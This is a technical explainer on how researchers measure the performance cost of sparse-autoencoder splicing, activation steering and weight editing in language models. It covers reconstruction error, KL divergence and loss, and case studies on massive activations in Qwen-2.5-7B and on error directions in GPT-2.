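# Which performance cost to report when an intervention alters a language model's internal representations

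## Internal interventions and four measures of what they cost

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. People usually change a trained model's output by changing the prompt or training the model further. An internal intervention instead alters the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes between input and output, or edits the weights that produce them. Interpretability researchers intervene to test whether they have understood a representation. Others intervene to make a model refuse more often, lose dangerous knowledge or state a fact differently.

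An intervention nearly always makes the model worse in some way. The altered model may predict ordinary text a little less accurately, miss exam questions it used to get right, or start refusing harmless requests. Researchers measure these effects in four main ways: reconstruction error, next-token loss, benchmark accuracy, and unintended changes in behavior.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way that most work on internal interventions assumes. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Each layer takes a linear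 projection of the vector as input, computes a result and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model maps the stream to one score per vocabulary item and converts the scores into next-token probabilities.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and tens of thousands in some large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so a change at layer 12 reaches every layer above. It also reaches later tokens, because attention copies information between positions. How the change affects the upper layers' computations depends on the context. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of adding a fixed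 vector on the output probabilities varies with the state it is added to. The size of a change at the point of intervention therefore doesn't alone determine the size of the change at the output.

### Splicing, steering and editing

Write x for the activation the model would have computed and x′ for the one it has after the intervention. Then

x′ = x + δ

and the families of intervention differ in where the displacement δ comes from.

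**Splicing** replaces an activation with an approximation of it, usually one from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that rebuilds an activation vector from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, give the general form, here with simpler letters:

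encoder: z = φ(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The activation x has d entries and the code z has m, with m much larger than d. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and each entry of z is the strength of that feature on this token. The function φ sets most entries to zero. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the squared error rewards accuracy and S penalizes codes with too much switched on. In the older design φ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and S adds up the feature strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and imposed a hard limit: their TopK function keeps the k largest entries, zeroes the rest, and leaves squared error as the main training objective. To splice, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, swaps x for x̂ and lets the remaining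 layers run on the substitute. Here δ = x̂ − x.

More training will not generally make δ vanish. With k features active, x̂ (leaving aside the constant b) lies in the k-dimensional space spanned by their directions. A finite dictionary has finitely many choices of k directions, so everything the SAE can rebuild exactly lies in a finite collection of k-dimensional subspaces. If k is smaller than d, these subspaces have zero volume in the full space. An activation with even a faint component spread over many directions falls outside them.

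Raising k far enough removes the error, but it also removes the sparsity that an SAE is meant to provide. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the stream. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for SAEs, includes a baseline close to this case. The baseline is principal component analysis, which re-expresses activations along their directions of greatest variance. With all its components, it reconstructs the activations perfectly, and about as many components are active as the model has dimensions.

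A wider dictionary at the same k helps only up to a point, at least in practice. When Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, the fit needed a term that no amount of width reduces. Putting 32 active features into that formula gives a floor of about a fifth of the activations' variance, and 128 active features lower it only to about 18 percent. They suggest that part of the activation may be unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar in middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. One part of the error, the part that no linear function of the activation predicts, stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different widths at the same sparsity. (The floor is a regularity of the SAEs people have trained, and no theorem guarantees it. An infinitely wide SAE could rebuild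 everything with a single active feature, by keeping one feature for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it.)

The penalty in the older design also makes every active feature too weak by the same amount. If a feature points in exactly the right direction and its true strength is a, the SAE's estimate z minimizes (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK.

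**Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behavior. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) the direction comes from a pair of contrasting prompts: run the model on both, subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiply by a coefficient, and add the result at that layer on new prompts. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, contrast averages over many prompts that express or suppress a behavior, and add the direction at every token of prompt and answer:

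h′ = h + α n̄ v

where h is the activation, v has length one, n̄ puts different layers on a common scale and α sets the strength. Other researchers steer by fixing the value of one SAE feature. The weights stay as they were, so taking the vector away restores the original model. The adjustable strength also means that a steering vector has no single cost. It has one for each α, and a reported figure means little without the strength that goes with it.

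**Editing** changes the weights. If a layer multiplies its input u by a matrix W, and an edit adds ΔW to that matrix, the layer's output moves by

δ = ΔW u

Changing a layer's weights by ΔW displaces its output by ΔWx, where x is the layer's input. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) give this formula in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* for pruning, which sets some weights to zero so that a model takes less compute to run, but it holds for any change of weights. The displacement depends on the input, and is large for inputs that line up with ΔW and zero for inputs at right angles to it. This makes knowledge editing conceivable, which means changing the weights so that the model states one chosen fact differently. ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), does this with a small update to one MLP matrix. Gupte and colleagues also give the average squared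 displacement, tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ describes how large the layer's inputs are in each direction and how they vary together. Two weight edits of equal size can therefore disturb the activations by very different amounts.

An edit stays in place for every later use of the model, and edits accumulate. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this accumulation that applies 100 edits to the same model one after another without restoring the original weights in between.

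### Reconstruction error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a very lazy alternative, which outputs the average activation x̄ every time. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

with E for the average over tokens. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no better than the average. Many papers report the complement, variance explained, so that 95 percent explained is an FVU of 0.05. The two don't always match exactly. Gupte and colleagues compute explained variance from the variance of the error, and a constant offset in every reconstruction drops out of that formula while it still counts in FVU.

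The division matters because raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation and reconstruction quadruples the squared error but leaves FVU unchanged. Later layers tend to have larger activations, as Gupte and colleagues point out, so raw errors from different layers or models are hard to compare.

Researchers can compute FVU from stored activations and the SAE, without using labels or running the layers above the splice. This makes it the easiest of the four measures to compute, and they can track it throughout training. FVU applies only to splicing, because a steering vector isn't meant to reconstruct anything. The nearest equivalent for steering or editing is the size of δ.

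### Next-token loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Here the altered model runs all the way to its output, on ordinary text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, next-token loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The cost of an intervention is the rise in loss, ΔL = L(altered) − L(original), which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost when the intervention is a splice. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a rise of ΔL multiplies perplexity by e^ΔL. Yin and colleagues report that splicing one public SAE into layer 6 of GPT-2 small raises the loss by 0.142 nats, or about 15 percent in perplexity. For one of their Gemma-2-2B SAEs, the rise is 0.031 nats, or about 3 percent. Some papers restate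 the rise as loss recovered, a share of the damage from deleting the activation, or as compute-equivalent cost, the training compute that would produce an equally good model.

Loss depends only on the probability of the one token that came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution p of the original model with the distribution q of the altered one:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and papers average the result over positions. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. With the original model first, the sum grows large when the altered model assigns near-zero probability to a token that the original model assigned high probability.

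Suppose a model is about to begin a reply, and the reply in the test text begins with "The".

| Next token | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sorry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The loss on this token is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats before and after, so ΔL is zero. The KL divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.3 ln 4 ≈ 0.42 nats.

Averaging over more text may or may not bring the change in loss closer to the KL divergence. If replies in the test text opened with "The", "You" and "Sorry" in the original model's proportions, the average rise in loss would be 0.42 nats, equal to the KL divergence. If "You" and "Sorry" each opened a quarter of the replies, gains on one would cancel losses on the other and the average rise would be zero. If the text followed the altered model's proportions, the loss would fall by 0.42 nats and the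 intervention would look like an improvement. KL stays at 0.42 in all three cases because it measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, rather than how well they match the text, which is what loss measures.

Both can be computed on unlabeled plain text. KL also needs the original model's full output distribution at each position. The core run of Karvonen and colleagues' suite, which includes splicing on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens each, took nine minutes per SAE on a single graphics card and needed no preparation.

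### Benchmark accuracy

Benchmark capability is accuracy on a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The cost is the drop:

ΔA = A(original) − A(altered)

Benchmarks require written questions and an answer key, and the computation needed to run them depends on the format. A multiple-choice question can be scored by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, while a mathematics problem usually requires generating a whole worked solution. The computation also multiplies with the number of interventions. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behavior on up to 500 target concepts, testing the adjustable ones at several strengths. They ran MMLU and two other question sets, on social bias and truthfulness,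 for all 500 concepts. To limit computation, they used a fixed subset of 50 concepts for competition mathematics, instruction following, language understanding and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training).

Accuracy counts each question only as right or wrong, so the probability of the correct option can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the score. Small drops are also hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error at 70 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 percentage points. Testing the model with and without the intervention on the same questions helps, because only questions whose result changes then contribute to the difference.

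### Changes in untargeted behavior

A behavioral side effect is a change in what the model does that the intervention was not meant to cause. In the earlier example with three opening words, a model that always picks the most probable token begins with "The" both before and after the intervention. If the model samples instead, the share of its replies that open with "Sorry" rises from one in ten to four in ten. Users would notice this change if "Sorry" usually leads into a refusal.

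Yang and colleagues measure such changes on the same prompts with and without steering:

ΔM = M(original) − M(altered)

M is the average score for a behavior other than the target, scored so that higher is better, and a positive ΔM means harm. But many behaviors, such as answer length, have no direction that is better for every user. Ong and colleagues therefore record only whether steering one behavior amplifies or suppresses each of the others, which they measure as the slope of the judged score over five values of the strength α. Whether a change is a side effect depends on the researcher's goal, since an experiment may be intended to lower the refusal rate even though the same change would be harmful in another experiment.

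The usual check for knowledge edits is narrower. *SCAN* (2026), which is about making many edits over a model's lifetime, measures locality, meaning whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, separately from general ability on benchmarks such as MMLU. Researchers can check locality by comparing answers before and after the edit, but for most other behaviors they need to generate new text and grade it, typically using a second language model with a scoring rubric.

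This measure therefore takes far more compute than the other three. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model and graded each on 67 behaviors, for more than eight million scores. They also had a model from another family re-grade a subset to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of judge (the rank correlation between the two was 0.93). The measure still covers only the listed behaviors, and it can detect one only if the prompts give the model occasion to show it. For that reason, Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts, ranging from vague requests to borderline harmful ones.

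### What a cost figure is evidence for

Papers usually report a performance cost to support a claim, and those claims vary widely. "This reconstruction is faithful" might mean that x̂ is close to x, that the model predicts the same text with x̂ in place, or that the named features play the same role in the model as the original activation. Gupte and colleagues argue that an SAE can keep good average scores for reconstruction and prediction while individual features fire on the wrong tokens, so the third claim is stronger than the first two. Whether an edit is safe to use depends on who will use the model and what they will ask it, so a test on encyclopedia text provides only indirect evidence of safety.

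Researchers report measures that take little compute more often than those that take a lot. A proxy cost is a measure that takes little compute and stands in for the cost that matters. Karvonen and colleagues use the word "proxy" for sparsity and reconstruction, the measures by which the field usually judges SAEs, and they regard good results on them as necessary but not sufficient. A proxy is good evidence when it rises and falls with the cost it replaces, which researchers can only check by measuring both on the same altered model.

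## Reconstruction error in Qwen-2.5-7B: how one dominant direction hides the rest

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. Splicing one into the model still raises next-token loss by 0.115 nats, or perplexity by 12 percent. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-9B explain only 93.3 percent of the variance, yet splicing one in raises loss by less, 0.080 nats.

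Qwen is the most extreme of the ten models studied. The others are GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models), two Llama models and two Gemma models. By default, the SAE for each model was a TopK SAE with 64 active features and four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. It was trained on five million activations from the middle of the model as it processed Wikipedia text.

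### Massive activations

Most of the variance that the Qwen SAEs explain comes from a small group of unusual tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using single entries of the activation vectors. They call an entry massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, at most four of the about 40,000 entries at a middle layer qualify. The largest is around 2,000, and the median is 0.2. The massive entries always occur in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

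These large values persist because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the values to one or two early MLPs. Later layers add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same dimensions, so the values remain until layers near the end add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the MLPs of the fourth and fifth blocks (out of 28) write the values, and the last two blocks cancel them. An SAE in the middle of the model therefore receives them at full size.

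The model's performance depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four entries in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69 to 37 percent and perplexity became infinite. Setting the entries to their average values instead barely changed either measure. The entries work like constants stored in the residual stream. Attention heads put much of their weight on the tokens that hold these entries, which lets a head add almost nothing when it has no useful information to move.

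A few huge vectors that all point the same way are enough to dominate the variance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the direction of the massive token's vector hardly changes from one input to another, or from one layer to the next. Suppose a fraction f of tokens is displaced by a distance A along such a direction. The variance along it is then

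f(1 − f)A²

If f = 0.02, A = 200, and all the other variation in the activations has a total variance of 1, then the variance along the direction is 784, or 99.87 percent of the total. These numbers are illustrative, but they aren't far from the values in Qwen, where about 1.9 percent of tokens have extreme activations.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for the activations of a single text, without subtracting their average. If the huge token's vector has squared length M and the others have squared lengths adding up to R, then a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, because projecting every vector onto the huge one already captures that much. To test the cause, they deleted what the first MLP adds at the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the dominant direction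 no longer formed.

This direction is the first component (PC1) in a principal component analysis. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for 70 percent (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models.

### Splitting the error in two

Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and e = x − x̂ the SAE's error on a token. The part of the error along v and the part at right angles to it, e⊥, obey Pythagoras's theorem:

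‖e‖² = (v·e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

The variance of the activations splits in the same way. If the total is V and PC1's share is w₁, then w₁V lies along v and (1 − w₁)V lies outside it. Each part has its own fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU₁ = E(v·e)² / (w₁V)

FVU⊥ = E‖e⊥‖² / ((1 − w₁)V)

Dividing the average squared error by V then gives

FVU = w₁ FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) FVU⊥

so the reported figure is an average of the two, weighted by variance. The SAEs reproduce PC1 almost exactly, and the error along it makes up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

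FVU⊥ ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen, PC1 holds a share w₁ = 0.99888 of the variance, which leaves 0.00112 outside it. Dividing the reported FVU of 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, which matches the 0.330 that Delisle and Tan measured directly. The SAEs miss 33.0 percent of the variance outside PC1, about 890 times the reported FVU.

By the same formula, an SAE could score well on Qwen by reconstructing only PC1. If it copied PC1 exactly and used the average in every other direction, it would have FVU₁ = 0 and FVU⊥ = 1. It would explain 99.89 percent of the variance while capturing none of the variation outside PC1. A perfect reconstruction would explain only 0.11 percentage points more.

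Delisle and Tan call FVU⊥ the content FVU, and their classification tests support the name. They trained linear classifiers on Qwen's activations for four tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. Average accuracy was 86.2 percent with the full activations, 86.3 percent with PC1 removed and 38.7 percent with PC1 alone.

### Removing the direction before training

With their correction, which they call bypass, the SAE does not have to reconstruct PC1. They subtract the average activation, compute v, remove the component (v·x)v from each activation, and train the SAE on what is left. When they splice the SAE into the model, they add the removed component and the average back to its output.

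Adding the PC1 component back is essential, because replacing it with its average value in Qwen raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. Doing the same to a random direction raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats.

The table gives the results for the nine models tested with both kinds of SAE. The value before each arrow is for the standard SAE, and the value after it is for the bypass SAE.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU (standard) | Content FVU | Splice cost (nats) |
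|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 → 0.278 | 0.238 → 0.213 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 → 0.147 | 0.159 → 0.147 |
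| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.176 → 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Qwen gains by far the most. Its content error falls by a third and its splice cost by 44 percent, while variance explained rises only from 99.963 to 99.976 percent, a change that is easy to miss. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on directions that overlap with PC1, which leaves almost none for the rest of the vector. Bypass frees those features. It also passes one extra number per token, but this explains almost none of the gain, since bypass with 63 features instead of 64 kept 99.4 percent of Qwen's improvement in content error.

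### How far reconstruction error and loss move together

Bypass lowered both content error and splice cost in all nine models, but the sizes of the two reductions don't match well. In Pythia-6.9B, content error fell by 1.9 percent and splice cost by 10.6 percent, while in Llama-3.1-8B they fell by 4.9 and 3.2 percent. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because each splice cost comes from one SAE and roughly 18,000 predictions. In a separate comparison that averaged three SAEs of each kind, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 nats with either kind, so its 8 percent gain in the table may not be real. Qwen's gain did appear in that comparison, where bypass lowered its loss from 2.505 to 2.462 nats.

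Across the nine models, FVU is a very poor guide to splice cost. Ranking the models by FVU gives the same order as ranking them by PC1's share, except for one swapped pair. Gemma-2-9B has the worst FVU but the lowest splice cost. Content FVU is hardly better. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. The rank correlation with splice cost, calculated from the figures behind the table, is −0.08 for FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. With nine models, neither is distinguishable from zero. Some mismatch is expected, because errors of equal size can affect a model's predictions very differently depending on their direction.

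FVU can also move the wrong way within a single model. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that the principal components have more similar variances, and undoes the rescaling afterward. The three methods compare as follows on Qwen, with 64 numbers per token for each:

| Method | FVU | Content FVU | Loss with SAE spliced in (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
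| Bypass | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 |

Whitening made FVU 2.4 times worse but improved the loss. By the decomposition above, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, where it evidently does little harm, probably because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. A small error along PC1 on a massive token mostly changes the vector's length, and the rescaling removes that change.

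Content FVU is the better proxy for loss in Qwen, but it does not always track loss. In GPT-2, whitening lowered content FVU slightly, from 0.137 to 0.134, but raised the loss by 0.022 nats.

### The same error from different features

Different features can also give the same reconstruction error, which matters for claims about what individual features mean. For example, two features can both point partly along PC1 while their remaining components are exactly opposite, so adding them in equal strength gives only PC1. Infinitely many such pairs reconstruct PC1 with zero error, and the TopK training objective does not favor any one of them.

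Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs settled on different combinations from run to run. They ranked each feature by how much the loss rises when that feature alone is set to zero in the spliced model. Among Qwen's top 50, only 6 percent had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with 48 percent across the whole dictionary. These features look important partly because removing one leaves nothing to cancel its partner's component perpendicular to the dominant direction. With bypass, the figure for the top 50 rose to 99.5 percent.

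The clearest evidence that FVU doesn't measure whether features recur between runs comes from GPT-2. In an experiment that kept PC1 in the activations and added a penalty on feature strengths, the share of top-50 features that recur between runs rose from 6 to 95 percent, while content FVU stayed at 0.139.

### How general the problem is

All the language-model SAEs in the study were trained on one corpus, in passages of at most 128 tokens. Passage length matters because massive activations often occur at the first token, which makes up a larger share of a short passage. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, content FVU was 8.1 times the reported FVU on 128-token passages, 3.0 times on 512-token passages and 1.5 times on 2,049-token passages. Excluding the first position cuts PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 to 3 percent, which nearly eliminates the problem without retraining, but in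 Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent.

The SAEs are also modest. Only about 5,100 of the 14,336 features in a standard Qwen SAE fired on more than roughly one token in a thousand, and longer training might well leave less than a third of the content missing. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, shows how much training length can matter. It compares small SAEs with eight active features, trained on two Pythia models. Variance explained was higher in the larger model (96 percent against 81), but splicing raised the loss by 77 percent there and by 66 percent in the smaller one, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. With 32 active features and ten times as much training, the two models' order by loss reversed.

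The ratio of content FVU to FVU varies a lot across released dictionaries, mainly because their makers treat extreme activations differently. Delisle and Tan measured a median of about 2.1 in *Gemma Scope 2*, the SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released. The median is only 1.02 to 1.05 in the earlier Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope and in OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI's SAEs scale each activation to length one before encoding it, so a massive token counts no more than any other. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

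The Qwen Team instead filtered out activations of extreme length when training *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its collection of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Delisle and Tan estimate that the filter removes about 0.8 percent of activations at early and middle layers. On the remaining activations, the ratio is about 1.03. With the extreme activations included, one early-layer SAE has an FVU of 1.02, which is worse than always outputting the average. The good score therefore applies only to ordinary tokens, and anyone who splices such an SAE into a model would do well to leave the extreme tokens' activations unchanged. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs trained with such a filter and spliced in at every token gave a loss of 2.87 nats, compared with 2.50 for the standard ones.

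### Why papers still report FVU

FVU takes the least compute of the four measures, and it matches what the SAE learns to do. On a fixed set of activations, FVU's denominator is constant, so minimizing squared error is equivalent to minimizing FVU.

FVU is also a reasonable way to compare SAEs on the same activations. They share the same w₁, so as long as each reproduces PC1 almost exactly, dividing by 1 − w₁ changes every score by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The whitened Qwen SAE is an exception because most of its error lies along PC1. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses FVU as its main metric for comparing several SAE designs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Computing content FVU as well requires one principal component analysis of the stored activations, but no further runs of the language model. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 tokens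 for this analysis.

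## Reconstruction error against next-token predictions in GPT-2

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee measured how much the direction of an SAE's error matters in GPT-2 small. He compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, and the reconstructions usually changed the model's next-token predictions two to four times as much. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later reran the experiment in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and confirmed the gap, but found that most of it came from the choice of random vector.

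### Random vectors at the same distance

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. The text was 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. For one layer at a time, the experiment went as follows:

1. Run the model normally, record each activation x and its reconstruction x̂, and compute the distance between them, ε = ‖x̂ − x‖.
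2. Splice in x̂ at every position, and compute the KL divergence and the rise in loss.
3. Draw a random direction u of length one, run the model with x + εu in place of x, and compute both again.

The two substitutes have the same squared error on every token, so they also have the same FVU. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions raised KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, and raised the loss two to four times as much.

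The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upward, so these averages did not come from just a few extreme tokens. The effect still varied a lot between tokens. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random vectors each, many raised KL about as much as a typical random vector, and many others raised it far more.

For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect because such an SAE replaces one layer's contribution, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. That is a good reason to expect a smaller KL, but a weaker reason to expect a smaller ratio, since the random vector also replaces only one layer's contribution. One reader who repeated the test on GPT-2's first attention layer got a very large KL from random noise, probably because the noise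 rotated the activation by a larger angle.

### Controls for length and accumulation

The SAEs in this experiment used the older penalty, which causes shrinkage. To test whether shrinkage explained the gap, Gurnee kept the original activation's direction but reduced its length to match the reconstruction's, and KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made KL slightly higher than leaving it unstretched. The damage in the residual stream therefore comes from the reconstruction's direction. In the attention SAEs, length explained more of the gap, by an amount that depended on the layer.

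Errors might also accumulate across tokens. Random errors at different positions are independent, so they partly cancel when attention combines information from many tokens. The sum of n independent errors of length ε typically has length √n ε, while the sum of n identical errors has length nε. If an SAE makes similar errors on neighboring tokens, they could therefore do more damage than random ones.

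Gurnee tested whether accumulation explains the gap by replacing the activation only at position 32 and measuring KL there and at the next 16 positions. All the substitutes produced lower KL this way. But the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random vector's at positions 32 and 33 in every layer, except at position 33 in layer 11, so accumulation can't be the main cause of the gap.

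Gurnee proposed that SAE papers report KL alongside the KL from substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, and preferred KL to loss recovered because KL covers the whole distribution. In response, a reader questioned whether an SAE should have to preserve the whole distribution. If splicing in the reconstruction lowers the correct token's probability, it has probably lost something the model computes, but a reshuffling of probability among wrong tokens may be noise that no explanation needs to reproduce. KL gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability, which partly answers the objection.

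### Directions that the model ignores

Gurnee also objected to the baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and later layers may respond only to the directions in which activations normally vary. If so, much of a random vector's length lies in directions that have no effect.

For small displacements δ, KL is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction. Suppose the model responds equally to r of the d directions and ignores the rest. A random vector has on average a fraction r/d of its squared length in the directions that matter, so its KL is r/d times that of an equally long error lying wholly within them. In Gurnee's example, a model that uses 500 of 1,000 dimensions gives a ratio of two. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 correspond to a model that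 responds to roughly 170 to 350 of them. Real sensitivity surely varies more gradually, and SAE errors may be too large for the approximation. Still, a gap of this size could arise without any special defect in the SAE.

A second objection is that errors along true features should do more damage than noise spread over many directions. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, derived this from the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. The features must then overlap and interfere slightly with one another, so the model needs some way to suppress small interference. This can suppress random noise, which changes thousands of features slightly, but should work less well on an error that changes a few features by a large amount. SAE errors may well be concentrated in this way, because an SAE with few active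 features has to leave some out.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested the hypothesis by changing GPT-2 small's activation at the last token of ten-token texts. In one example, KL barely changed until they had rotated the activation about 40 degrees in a random direction. KL began to rise sooner when they moved the activation toward one from an unrelated text, which they used as a stand-in for a few feature directions. Noise with equal strength in every direction had far less effect than noise with the mean and covariance of real activations, and they concluded that equal-strength noise was a poor baseline.

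Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in that test. A step from x toward another activation y goes along y − x, so it partly deletes the original activation whatever y is. They took the difference between two unrelated activations instead:

y₁ − y₂

If activations are sums of features plus a constant, subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and leaves a combination of features. Directions obtained this way from real activations had nearly the same effect on the output as differences between random vectors with the same covariance. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to steps toward real activations than to random ones, but the same flaw may affect any test whose step starts by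 moving away from x.

With the new baselines, Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. The random substitutes' average KL was generally much closer to the reconstructions'. At layer 6, SAEs of several sparsities had nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched noise. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears with the better baseline, a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

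The first objection therefore explains much of Gurnee's gap. At least at layer 6, SAE errors do about as much damage as other errors that vary the way activations do. But FVU is still an incomplete measure of the damage, because it ignores the direction of the error.

This could matter even when researchers compare SAEs of the same design. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of ordinary SAEs at layer 6 to the same range of lengths, and the errors of SAEs with fewer active features changed the predictions more. A sparser SAE therefore degrades the model's predictions more, because its errors are usually longer and are also more harmful at a given length.

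### Which parts of the error raise the loss

Engels and colleagues divided SAE error in another way. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error e from the activation:

e = Bx + r

The term Bx is the linear part of the error, and r is the part that no linear function of the activation predicts. The fit used 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and the rest were used for testing. Depending on the SAE, the linear part explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Large and small SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

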